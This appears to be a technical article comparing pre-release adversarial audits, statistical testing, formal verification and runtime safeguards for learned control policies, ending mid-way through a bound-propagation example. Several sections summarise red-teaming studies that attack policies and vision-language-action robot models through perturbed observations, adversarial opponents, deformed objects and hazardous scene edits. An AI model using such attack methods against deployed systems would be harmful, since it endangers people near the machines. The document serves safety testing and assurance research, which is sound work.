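# Auditing Learned Control Policies Before Release, Compared with Verification, Testing and Runtime Safeguards

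## Learned controllers and the three claims an assurance method can make

A learned control policy is a function, nearly always a neural network, that maps a machine's observations to its next action. Engineers train it instead of writing its rules by hand. These policies can steer cars, fly aircraft and move robots, and some of their mistakes can kill people. Anyone who wants to release one has to give reasons to think it is safe enough, and the reasons engineers usually give for software apply poorly to learned policies.

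In a vulnerability audit, an adversary, either a person or a program, searches a trained policy for conditions that make it fail before it is released. Engineers can also try to prove the policy safe, test it statistically in simulation, or add safeguards that step in during operation. These methods support different conclusions: that the policy can crash, that it cannot crash in some set of situations, or that crashes are rare.

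### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the network in a simulator (sometimes on the real machine), scores its behaviour with a numerical reward, and adjusts the network's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) uses the example of a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. A designer might reward such a vehicle for arriving, penalise it for each collision, and let it learn how to drive by trial and error.

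The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward R for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total:

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

The E stands for an average over episodes, where an episode is one complete run from a starting condition to an end. Training works to increase this average.

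Imitation learning is a form of supervised learning and needs no reward. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes supervised learning as learning a function from example pairs of inputs and outputs. For a controller, the inputs are recorded observations and the outputs are the actions a human driver or pilot took at those moments. The network learns to reproduce the expert's choices, but only from situations the expert encountered.

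A trained control policy works in a closed loop. It receives an observation and outputs an action, which changes the state of the machine and its surroundings, and that new state produces the next observation. If a policy steers a car slightly too far to the right, its next observation comes from the car's new position, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph has no influence on the next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because errors compound over a long run.

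Suppose a lane-keeping policy lets the car drift by two centimetres a second, and the car starts with 60 centimetres to spare. No single steering command looks wrong, but after half a minute the car starts to leave its lane. Training by imitation makes this worse because good drivers seldom drive close to the edge of the lane. The recordings therefore hold few examples of how to recover from there, and the drift takes the car into the situations the policy was trained on least.

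### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

Aviation has the most explicit rules for safety-critical software, so it shows most clearly how learned controllers fail to fit existing standards. Under those standards, engineers write down what the system shall do, break that into smaller requirements, and trace each one to the code that implements it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, find that a neural network breaks this traceability. Its behaviour is learned from data and stored in numerical weights that nobody can read, so engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "keep clear of other aircraft" to a line of code.

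Test coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. In a conventional program, engineers can use coverage to find branches their tests have never run, which are obvious places to look for bugs. In a neural network, every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can yield 100% coverage.

US and European aviation regulators accept that conventional assurance techniques do not fully suit learned systems. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), these techniques assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) concedes that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking system requirements down into component requirements. Replacement rules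 are unfinished. EASA's draft specifications of November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning for later, as Unmanned Airspace reported in *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA did not open draft guidance on reinforcement learning for comment until June 2026. The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is still a draft, and the *WG 114* page of the EUROCAE working group writing it gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

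The FAA has so far agreed to something more modest than a network that flies the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a compact network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose this function because little depends on it, since the pilot reads the advice and decides.

When requirements and coverage are of little help, a high average score is not enough reason to accept a policy, because the policy may still fail disastrously on rare occasions. Suppose a task scores a completed trip at 100 points and a crash at −1,000. A cautious policy never crashes but loses a point per trip for slowness, so it averages 99. A faster policy crashes once in 100,000 trips and averages 100 − 1,100/100,000, or 99.989. Training that compares averages will keep the faster policy. A modest test would probably miss the problem too, since 1,000 trial runs have about a 99% chance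 of producing no crashes. A designer can raise the penalty for crashing, but a training program can only learn from crashes that occur in training, and at this rate there are very few.

### What a claim has to fix in advance

"The policy is safe" is too vague to prove or refute. Two things have to come first, and one of them is a specification: a precise statement of which behaviour counts as safe. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example from aircraft collision avoidance. Let h be the horizontal and v the vertical distance between two aircraft, in feet. The specification is then

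at all times, not (h < 500 and v < 100)

which rules out a near mid-air collision. A program can check any recorded flight against it. Note that the specification concerns both aircraft, so nobody can check it by looking at the policy alone.

Some specifications cover a single decision. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot with a laser range sensor has an obstacle straight ahead, and its network scores the actions forward, left and right. The specification requires that forward does not get the highest score for any sensor reading within a certain noise margin. This is an open-loop property, because it covers one decision and not where the robot goes next. It is easier to check than a property of whole episodes but guarantees less, because a robot that always turns away from an obstacle straight ahead may still hit something else.

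Writing specifications is harder than these examples suggest. Two distances define a near-collision, but it is much less clear which measurements define considerate driving near a school. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, judged that engineers could not yet turn the written standards of the time into formal statements for a checking tool. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, called the lack of unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

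Engineers also need to specify the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, traffic and tasks the system is approved for. They call these conditions the "operational design domain". A result that holds on dry motorways by day may not hold in snow at night, so Topcu and colleagues treat an assurance argument as useful only in its intended context.

### The three claims

Let x stand for everything in an episode that the policy does not control, such as the starting position, the wind, the sensor noise and the movements of other traffic. Let X be the set of all x under consideration. The policy is fixed, so each x leads to one course of events, f(x). If the policy or its surroundings involve chance, x can include the random draws too. Let ψ be the specification, and write f(x) ∈ ψ when the course of events satisfies it. This notation is slightly adapted from Corso and colleagues.

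An existence claim says that some condition makes the policy fail:

∃ x ∈ X : f(x) ∉ ψ

A single example of failure, called a counterexample, proves that a policy is unsafe. Auditors try to establish this claim, as do testers who practise falsification, which uses optimisation to search for failures in a simulator. A crash in light rain is more worrying than one that requires three freak gusts in a row, so Corso and colleagues define the harder task of finding the most likely of all the conditions that cause failure.

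A universal claim says that no condition in the set makes the policy fail:

∀ x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ ψ

Formal verification aims to establish a claim about every condition in X. If X is finite and small, engineers can test every condition. Usually X contains infinitely many conditions, because positions and speeds vary continuously, and only a mathematical argument can cover them all.

A probability claim says that failure is rare. It needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution over conditions that describes how often each kind occurs in service. With x drawn from that distribution, the claim is

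P(f(x) ∉ ψ) ≤ e

where e is a small number that the developer or regulator chooses (and has nothing to do with the base of natural logarithms). Statistical testing aims at this one.

For the same X and ψ, either the existence claim or the universal claim is true, but not both. A single counterexample settles which one, but a search that finds none does not settle it, because a failure may lie where nobody looked. Even a search that finds a failure may miss others, since falsification methods tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

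A policy with a known counterexample can still fail less than once in a million episodes, so finding a crash does not refute a claim that failures are rare. A proof, however, does limit the failure probability. If the universal claim holds for X, the policy can fail only in conditions outside X, so its failure probability is at most the chance of meeting such conditions. A proof for a set that covers 99% of real driving therefore still allows a failure rate of up to 1%, which is far too high for a car.

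All three claims are about f, which in practice is usually a simulator or a set of equations. If f models a car poorly, even a correct proof about f may not hold for the car.

### How many clean episodes a probability claim needs

Suppose testers run n episodes, drawn independently from the expected conditions, and see no failure. How large must n be before they can say the failure probability is below e?

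Assume the worst that they want to exclude, a policy that fails with probability e. Each episode is clean with probability 1 − e, and all n are clean with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For a policy that fails more often, the figure is lower still. If the testers accept a 5% risk of passing so bad a policy, they need

(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − e) is negative, gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e). The numerator is about −3.0. For small e, the denominator is very nearly −e. Hence

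n ≈ 3/e

For a failure rate of one in 100,000, the exact number required is 299,572 episodes without a failure, or about 300,000. If an episode is an hour of driving, that is 34 years of nonstop driving. A simulator can run many episodes in parallel, which makes 300,000 feasible, but a target of one in a billion would require three billion episodes.

The 5% means that a policy with a failure rate of e or worse would pass this test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the policy is safe with 95% probability. Reducing the chance to one in a hundred takes about 4.6/e episodes. To allow for one failure and still support the same claim at the 5% level, testers must plan beforehand for about 4.7/e episodes, or some 474,000 in the example.

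The rule also assumes that the episodes are independent, which is false if the 300,000 episodes are minor variations on a hundred road layouts. If developers retrain the policy halfway through, f changes and the count must restart. The episodes must also come from the expected conditions, so testers cannot simply count an adversary's unsuccessful attempts to cause a failure. Testers can shorten the work with importance sampling, in which they try hard conditions more often than these occur and reweight the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

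### Access, and the four approaches

The claims an outsider can investigate depend partly on access. Testers with black-box access can only feed inputs to the policy and observe its outputs, while those with white-box access can also read its weights. Black-box access is enough to run episodes, which is why black-box methods extend to large and complicated systems. Proving something about a network generally requires white-box access, but that access doesn't guarantee a proof. Corso and colleagues noted in 2020 that networks with millions of weights were generally too large for the verification techniques of the time, so testers had to treat them as black boxes anyway.

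The choice of search algorithm also depends on access to the simulator. Some algorithms need to restart an episode from a chosen moment and try a different disturbance, so they can't be used with a simulator that only runs whole episodes from the beginning. How much access a regulator should have is unsettled, and EASA lists it among the questions authorities may want to raise with applicants.

In a vulnerability audit, an adversary looks for a counterexample in a fixed policy before release. In formal verification, engineers try to prove a universal claim, for instance by bound propagation, which computes limits on a network's outputs from limits on its inputs. In simulation and statistical testing, testers run many episodes to find failures or estimate how often they occur. Runtime safeguards are separate mechanisms that monitor the policy in operation and override unsafe actions. Developers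 present them with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Unlike the other methods, safeguards change what the claim is about. Once a safeguard can override the policy, f describes the policy and safeguard together, so a policy with known counterexamples may be part of a system that has none.

Auditing is much harder to distinguish from adversarial testing in simulation. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes an adversary that picks disturbances to make a system fail, a description that would also fit an audit. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, puts falsification, failure-probability estimation, reachability analysis and runtime monitoring into one framework. An auditor and a test engineer may well run the same optimiser on the same simulator, but for different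 purposes. The test engineer may be debugging a policy that is still changing, or measuring a failure rate, and can use a counterexample as training data. The auditor has a finished policy and a release decision to inform, and a serious counterexample is a reason to hold the release.

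## The case for auditing a finished policy

Auditors argue that random testing is inefficient when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 100,000 episodes, nearly every random test covers conditions the policy handles well. An adversary that can tell which conditions are hard for the policy can test only those.

Auditors also have a reason to wait until training is over. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. A frozen policy is easier to study because its behavior stays the same while an adversary learns it by trial and error. Any failure the adversary finds will also be present in the released policy.

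### Searching where the policy is weakest

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind made an early, detailed version of this argument in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They imagine a car company that decides one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles is then worse than no car, and the company has to drive at least that far to find out whether its car is safe enough. For 95% confidence, it has to drive about 300 million miles. The researchers warned that this much testing could be prohibitively expensive.

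Their alternative exploits a difference in cost. Running a policy takes a real car and a supervisor, or at least a physics simulation, whereas a small neural network can rate a situation almost for free. So they trained a second network to predict where the policy would fail, and ran the policy mainly there. The ideal predictor is

f\*(x) = P(the policy fails, given that the episode starts from x)

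Here x covers only the starting condition, which testers can choose, such as the shape of a race track or a robot's initial pose. Random events may also occur later in the episode, and testers can neither choose nor observe them.

If testers knew f\* exactly, they would find a failure fastest by repeatedly running the policy from the starting condition with the highest value. In practice they have only an estimate, f, whose highest point may be wrong, so the search works in rounds. Each round draws many starting conditions from the natural distribution (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses in the experiments), ranks them by f, and runs the policy once from the top-ranked one. If the policy doesn't fail, the next round begins with a fresh draw. Because every candidate comes from the natural distribution, the search cannot find failures in conditions that never occur.

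### Why the predictor learns from weaker versions

A network that predicts failures must be trained on examples of failure, and a good policy rarely fails. One of the two test policies controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Running the finished policy for as many episodes as it was trained on would produce two or three falls, far too few to train the network.

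Uesato and colleagues took their examples from weaker versions of the same policy. The policy falls more often early in training, and also when the training program adds random noise to its actions, a common way to make it explore. Developers can record these episodes during training, so they need no extra runs to collect the data. The predictor receives the starting condition and two numbers that measure training progress and the amount of noise. To rate the finished policy, testers set these numbers to their final values.

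A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability is g(x)·h(θ), where g is the difficulty of starting condition x and h is the general weakness of version θ. A version that is 100 times weaker then gives 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may still be badly wrong about h for the finished policy, because it hardly ever fails. But h multiplies the failure probability by the same amount for every starting condition, so an error in h doesn't change how they rank.

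Real policies do not factorise so neatly, and the method depends on the finished policy failing in roughly the same ways as its predecessors. If training removes all the old weaknesses and leaves a new one, f will not identify it, as the researchers acknowledge. An outside auditor who receives only the finished policy also has no training records to learn from.

### Estimating a failure rate from hard tests

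A guided search shows that a policy can fail but not how often it will. Failures are common in the search because the search selects for them. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the density of starting conditions in the natural distribution and q(x) the density the testers use. They run n episodes with starts drawn from q, and write Cᵢ = 1 if episode i fails and Cᵢ = 0 if it does not. The estimated failure probability is

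P̂ = (1/n) Σ Cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

A failure from a start that the testers pick 50 times too often therefore counts as a fiftieth of a failure. On average the correction is exact, because

∫ q(x) · f\*(x) · p(x)/q(x) dx = ∫ p(x) f\*(x) dx

and the right-hand side is the true failure probability. The testers' choice of q cancels out. This works for any q that gives every dangerous start some chance of selection, so a poor predictor does not bias the estimate. It does make the estimate noisier.

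The best q is the one that makes the estimate least noisy. Uesato and colleagues show that it is

q(x) ∝ √f\*(x) · p(x)

The variance of the estimate depends on the average squared contribution of an episode, which is ∫ f\*p²/q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least (∫ √f\* p)², with equality exactly when q is proportional to √f\* p.

Suppose 1% of starting poses are hard, with a failure probability of 1 in 100, and the other 99% are easy, with a failure probability of 1 in a million. The policy then fails about once in 10,000 episodes overall. The square roots of the two failure probabilities are 0.1 and 0.001, so the rule raises the odds of choosing a hard pose over an easy one by a factor of 100. About half of the tests then start from hard poses, and about one test in 200 ends in failure. Testers need about 1/25 as many episodes as they would with random testing to reach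 the same precision.

Sampling in proportion to f\* itself would send 99% of the tests in this example to hard poses. An occasional failure from an easy pose would then count about a hundredfold, and the estimate would be exactly as noisy as one from random testing. Sampling in proportion to the square root avoids this by keeping enough tests on the easy poses.

### What guided testing found

Uesato and colleagues tried the method on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car that fails if it hits a wall. For each task they trained five policies, then measured how long it took to find a failure and how many episodes it took to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

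| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, guided search (median) | 5 | 33 |
| Failure probability, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure probability, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The gain is much larger for finding a failure than for estimating a failure rate, because a search can concentrate on a single weak spot while an estimate has to cover all of them. The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

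A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This found humanoid failures in a median of 10,000 episodes, but it found none for one of the five humanoid policies and none in driving. A policy can learn to handle the starting conditions on which it once failed and remain weak on similar ones.

The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at different points in training, to see whether testing could identify the most reliable one. Random testing over 500,000 episodes found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it gave no basis for choosing among them. The policy they selected using guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one they selected using random testing. Because reliability rose and fell during training, the newest version was not the safest.

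These large gains are relative to plain random testing. Uesato and colleagues did not run older methods for estimating rare events, because they expected them to do badly when each episode yields only a pass or a fail. They also warn that if f underestimates the risk of some dangerous starts, a limited number of tests will often miss those starts and the estimate will be too low. As a precaution, testers can run random tests alongside, which at most doubles the number of tests.

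Two 2026 papers use estimators of this kind. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* applies one to a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot. The policy fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 280,000 episodes to collect 100 failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* uses the technique to certify failure probabilities for whole sets of starting states.

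### Altered observations

Other adversaries can interfere throughout an episode, for example by changing what the policy observes. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested this on four Atari games with policies from three different training algorithms. In the white-box version, the adversary used the network's weights to find the small change to the screen image that would most disturb the choice of action. Changing each pixel by at most a thousandth of its range often cut the score by half or more. That is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so saving the image in that format would erase the change.

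In the black-box version, the adversary trained its own policy for the same game, computed the changes for that policy, and used them against the target. The changes were less effective when the adversary knew less about how the target had been trained, but they still lowered the score considerably in most games. Withholding a policy's weights therefore gives only partial protection.

How much these results matter for a car or robot depends on whether anything could alter its observations in this way. An adversary would have to break into the machine to rewrite every pixel, so sensor errors are a more plausible cause. The pattern of a sensor error can matter more than its size. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) disturbed the readings of a wheeled robot in a simulated navigation task. The robot still reached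 its goal when they spread a fixed amount of disturbance evenly over its readings, but it ran into hazards and never arrived when they concentrated the same amount on the readings from in front of it.

### Opponents and other road users

Gleave and colleagues studied an adversary that controls a second body in the same simulated world as the policy. It can influence the policy only by moving that body, not by tampering with observations, and it has only black-box access to the policy. Because the policy under test is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment, so finding a way to beat it becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

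The targets were published policies for two-player games between simulated robots. Their developers had trained them for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which a policy practises against copies of its opponent. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as long. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

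To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner by fixing its reading of the opponent's position at a constant value. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. Seeing the adversary's body evidently caused the falls. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain them, since opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

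The attack did not work everywhere. In a sumo game the adversary would lose at once if it fell, so it knelt in the middle of the ring. Kneeling beat one policy in 88% of games but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. Four-legged robots, which give an adversary fewer joints to pose, were much harder to beat.

In a later article, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) recommended testing safety-critical policies by attacking them. The beaten policies had performed well on average against a range of opponents, and the adversaries do not look dangerous to people, so a person would have had trouble finding these failures by hand. Researchers later used similar attacks to beat top Go programs.

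In a game, any loss counts against the policy, but in traffic a determined driver can hit even a perfect car. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, therefore wanted only crashes for which the tested car would be to blame. They criticised adaptive stress testing, a search for likely failures in simulation, because simulated pedestrians had caused most of the crashes it found. In their own test, the adversary drove along a straight motorway with the tested car behind it. The adversary could brake and accelerate within set limits but could not ram anyone, and in every crash the tested car ran into the adversary's car.

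The two policies tested, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, were both supposed to stay two seconds behind the car in front. In earlier tests, engineers had scripted the lead car's movements, including emergency manoeuvres, for ten simulated hours per policy. Neither policy crashed, and the imitation policy looked safer because it never came closer than 1.7 seconds, while the other came within 1.1. But in 50,000 episodes against the adversary for each policy, the imitation policy crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement learning policy 16 times.

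The recordings showed that whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, the imitation policy accelerated to close it, even if the car ahead was braking hard. An engineer can act on that finding, and there was no sign of the fault in the ten clean hours. The counts are not crash rates, though, because the adversary was learning as it went and no ordinary driver behaves like it. And the adversary made the reinforcement learning policy crash only when the lead car was allowed to go faster than it had in that policy's training.

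### Pushes, commands and sensor errors

A walking robot must cope with shoves, abrupt commands and errors in sensing its balance. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries to combine such disturbances against ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They began with a simple policy in simulation and pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction, about the weight of 10 kilograms. Four standard push tests, with random or maximum forces, produced no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

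The researchers then asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try to make the robot fall. Each had five minutes at a joystick, with control over the pushes and some of the robot's commands, and three succeeded. The quickest of them needed 4 seconds on average, while an adversary restricted to similar information and reaction speed needed 1.4 seconds. Five-minute trials don't show what an experienced tester could do in a week, but the results suggest that informal testing by engineers, a common way of checking such robots, misses weaknesses like these.

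The researchers also tested a harder target, a policy that had guided robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in caves and tunnels, and that rarely fails in the field. They kept the disturbances small, limiting errors in the robot's estimate of its orientation to three degrees and forces on its feet to 15 newtons. They checked the three-degree limit against measurements, which showed errors of nearly that size on an ordinary indoor floor. Commands, orientation errors or forces alone never made the robot fall, but any two of them together did, so a test programme that varies one factor at a time would have passed this policy.

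How the researchers scored the adversary also mattered. Researchers usually reward an adversary for lowering the policy's own reward. Here that made the robot walk badly but not fall, because a policy's reward mostly measures how well it follows commands. The adversary made the robot fall only when its score depended on falls. An auditor therefore needs to specify what counts as failure, because the training reward is a poor substitute for that specification.

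### Objects and scenes

Robot arms encounter objects that differ slightly from those in training. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes of shape that make a policy fail. Their program bends a digital model of an object by moving a few points on its surface, runs the policy on the result in simulation, and bases its next attempts on the most damaging shapes. It needs only black-box access to the policy. On 22 household objects, the worst shapes cut the success rate of a grasping policy by 76% on average. When the search was limited to slight deformations, they still cut it by 58%.

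Random deformations of the same points did nearly as well, with a cut of 65%. Much of the result therefore comes from varying the shape, which standard tests with fixed objects never do. The targeted search helped, but less than in the humanoid experiments, because failures here were common.

Vision-language-action models are policies that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output a robot's movements. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models by adding one hazardous or fragile object near the path of the robot's hand, then moving it in small steps until the robot did something unsafe. The instruction stayed the same, and a safe policy still had to be able to complete the original task. Within ten steps, the method produced unsafe behaviour in 65% to 95.5% of trials, depending on the model.

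The more capable models behaved unsafely more often. OpenVLA, the weakest, completed 76.5% of its tasks in ordinary scenes and behaved unsafely in 65% of the altered ones. An improved version of the same model completed 97% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%. A robot that seldom reaches its target has fewer chances to pick up a knife on the way, so few unsafe trials in an audit may reflect incompetence. In most of the unsafe trials, the robot was working on its task and had not broken down.

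### Which failures appeared on real machines

All of these searches ran in simulators. The three more recent studies of robots also report tests on hardware, but Uesato et al., Huang et al., Gleave et al. and Kuutti et al. do not.

Shi and colleagues replayed their attack on a real ANYmal on flat ground. They used only false commands and orientation errors because they could not accurately reproduce the simulated forces. The real robot lost its balance, as the simulated one had. When they scaled the orientation errors down to two degrees, both robots stayed up. This is good evidence that the simulator had the right threshold for this weakness, but they did not test the attacks with pushes on the real robot.

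Goel and colleagues printed two deformed plugs and had a robot arm insert each one 40 times. The arm succeeded 90% of the time with the normal plug, and 22.5% and 55% of the time with the deformed ones, compared with 25% and 45% for the deformed plugs in simulation. Deforming a mustard bottle lowered grasping success from 80% to 30%, and deforming a screwdriver lowered it from 90% to 35%. The researchers caution that results for other tasks and objects may not transfer as well from simulation to a real robot.

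RedVLA tested two models on a real arm that had to pick up a cup, a carrot or a pear. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time in ordinary scenes. When a knife lay on the target or cups stood in the way, the arm grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. Each task had only ten trials, and the researchers arranged the scenes by hand, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often it would happen in a kitchen.

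### Whether retraining helped

A developer who receives a list of failures will usually want to train on them, and this reliably fixes those failures. After Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against its adversary, that adversary's success rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first. It had to trip the runner up instead of confusing it, which the researchers took as a sign of progress. The retrained runner also did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 57% of games instead of 48%.

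The result for the walking robot was more encouraging. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition policy with the adversary present in 5% of episodes. A second attempt to train an adversary failed, even with orientation errors of up to five degrees, and the robot followed commands about as accurately as before. But one failed search with one method doesn't rule out other weaknesses. In a simpler experiment, the same team had repaired a policy against pushes towards one side, and a new adversary then toppled it by pushing towards the other.

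Retraining on deformed plugs raised the real arm's success rate from 22.5% to 90% on one plug and from 55% to 82.5% on the other. Goel and colleagues trained a separate policy for each plug and tested it on the shape it had trained on. They did not then search for new shapes that would make the retrained policies fail, so the experiment shows that the original failures could be repaired but does not establish that the new policies were robust.

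Too much practice against an adversary can also do harm, because a policy under constant attack may learn to be timid all the time. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, distinguishes this timidity from removing a weakness, and attacks only at a few critical moments to prevent it. RedVLA did not retrain its models, but used the failures to train a separate monitor that stops the robot. The monitor cut unsafe behaviour from 91% to 31% on tasks it had trained on and from 98% to 47% on new ones.

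### What an audit report should state

Almost any policy will fail if the adversary has enough freedom, so a report that a policy "can fail" is of little use for a release decision. The report should identify the exact version tested and state what the adversary was given, including access to the policy (black-box or white-box), to the simulator, and to the kind of training records that guided search requires. *PASA-KV* (2026), a study of attacks on robot-control models, records the access it assumed and the version it attacked.

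An audit report should also give the budget, in episodes and computing time, and the number of separate searches. Kuutti et al. and Shi et al. both found that a training run tends to settle on one way of causing failure, and that another run may settle on a different one. Ten short searches can therefore reveal more kinds of failure than a single long search. The budget matters most when an audit finds no failures, because that result means little if the search was brief.

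The allowed conditions need the most justification. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, propose three tests of realism for altered observations. An altered observation must describe a situation that could exist. The alteration should affect only a few known readings, so that a faulty sensor could have caused it. Severe alterations should also be rare within an episode. These tests are rough, as the researchers acknowledge, but they give a developer specific criteria to dispute. Measured limits, such as the three-degree error on an indoor floor, are better.

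For each failure, the report should describe the conditions in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it, and state how many trials any percentage is based on. Reporting the imitation policy's 11,227 crashes would be badly misleading without explaining that they occurred over 50,000 episodes with a learning adversary. Platforms such as *RedPhys* (2026), which tests models for driving, grasping and other physical tasks, produce reusable test sets along with their robustness reports. Auditors can run these test sets on the next version of a model, although a pass is weaker evidence if developers have trained on the same cases.

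Severity depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily it occurs. RedVLA divides harm into damage to objects, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot and harm to the surroundings. Bissey and colleagues rank attacks by their effect on how an episode ends, because a policy can choose a different action and still finish safely. To measure how easily a failure occurs, auditors can report the smallest disturbance that causes it or, if they know how often the conditions occur, estimate its probability by importance sampling. A fall caused by three degrees of sensor error on a level floor is a reason to delay release, while a fall that takes thirty degrees might only be a reason to replace the sensor.

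## The case for formal verification

A proof covers every condition in a set, while an audit tries only some of them. Marzari and colleagues consider formal verification essential for safety-critical policies because testing alone cannot rule out rare failures.

A failed proof can be useful too, because the attempt often produces a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, proving the claim in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A verification tool that finishes gives a definite answer either way, but it may not finish. The main difficulty in this field is how long proofs take.

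### Checking a single decision

The most mature tools examine one decision at a time. Let f now stand for the network alone, which turns one observation x into an output. Engineers choose a set X of observations, such as all readings within a noise margin of a typical one, and a set Y of unsafe outputs. For the robot with an obstacle straight ahead, Y contains every output that gives "forward" the highest score. The network is unsafe on X if

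∃ x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y

A constraint-solving tool writes the network as a list of equations, adds the conditions x ∈ X and f(x) ∈ Y, and looks for values that satisfy all of them at once. Any solution is a counterexample. If the tool proves that no solution exists, the network is safe on X.

The equations are hard to solve because networks are not linear. Most networks in this field consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output 0 if z is negative and z otherwise. Once a tool has fixed which of these two linear rules each neuron follows, the rest is a linear problem that standard software solves quickly. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of rules, or about 10⁹⁰ for a small network of 300 neurons. Good solvers never list them all, because when they find that two choices contradict each other, they discard every combination that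 contains both.

### Enclosing every output

Bound propagation works with ranges instead of combinations. A tool starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each neuron in the first layer, then uses those to compute ranges for the second layer, and so on to the output. The resulting enclosure R contains every output the network can produce from X, and usually some it cannot produce.

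If R and Y do not overlap, the network is safe on X. If they partly overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only outputs that never occur. If R lies entirely inside Y, every observation in X leads to an unsafe output.

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how this works. Its input x is a sensor reading between 0.9 and 1.1, and it computes

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

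y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.15

The robot drives forward if y is positive, which would be unsafe for these readings. Since x − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.1, and so does h₂. Adding the ranges and subtracting 0.15 gives

y ∈ [−0.15, 0.05]

This range includes positive values, so the tool has not proved anything yet. It can get a tighter range by splitting the readings at x = 1. For x between 0.9 and 1, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ is at most 0.1, so y lies in [−0.15, −0.05]. For x between 1 and 1.1, h₂ is always 0 and h₁ is at most 0.1, so y lies in the same range. Neither case allows a positive y, which proves that the robot does not drive forward for any reading in X.

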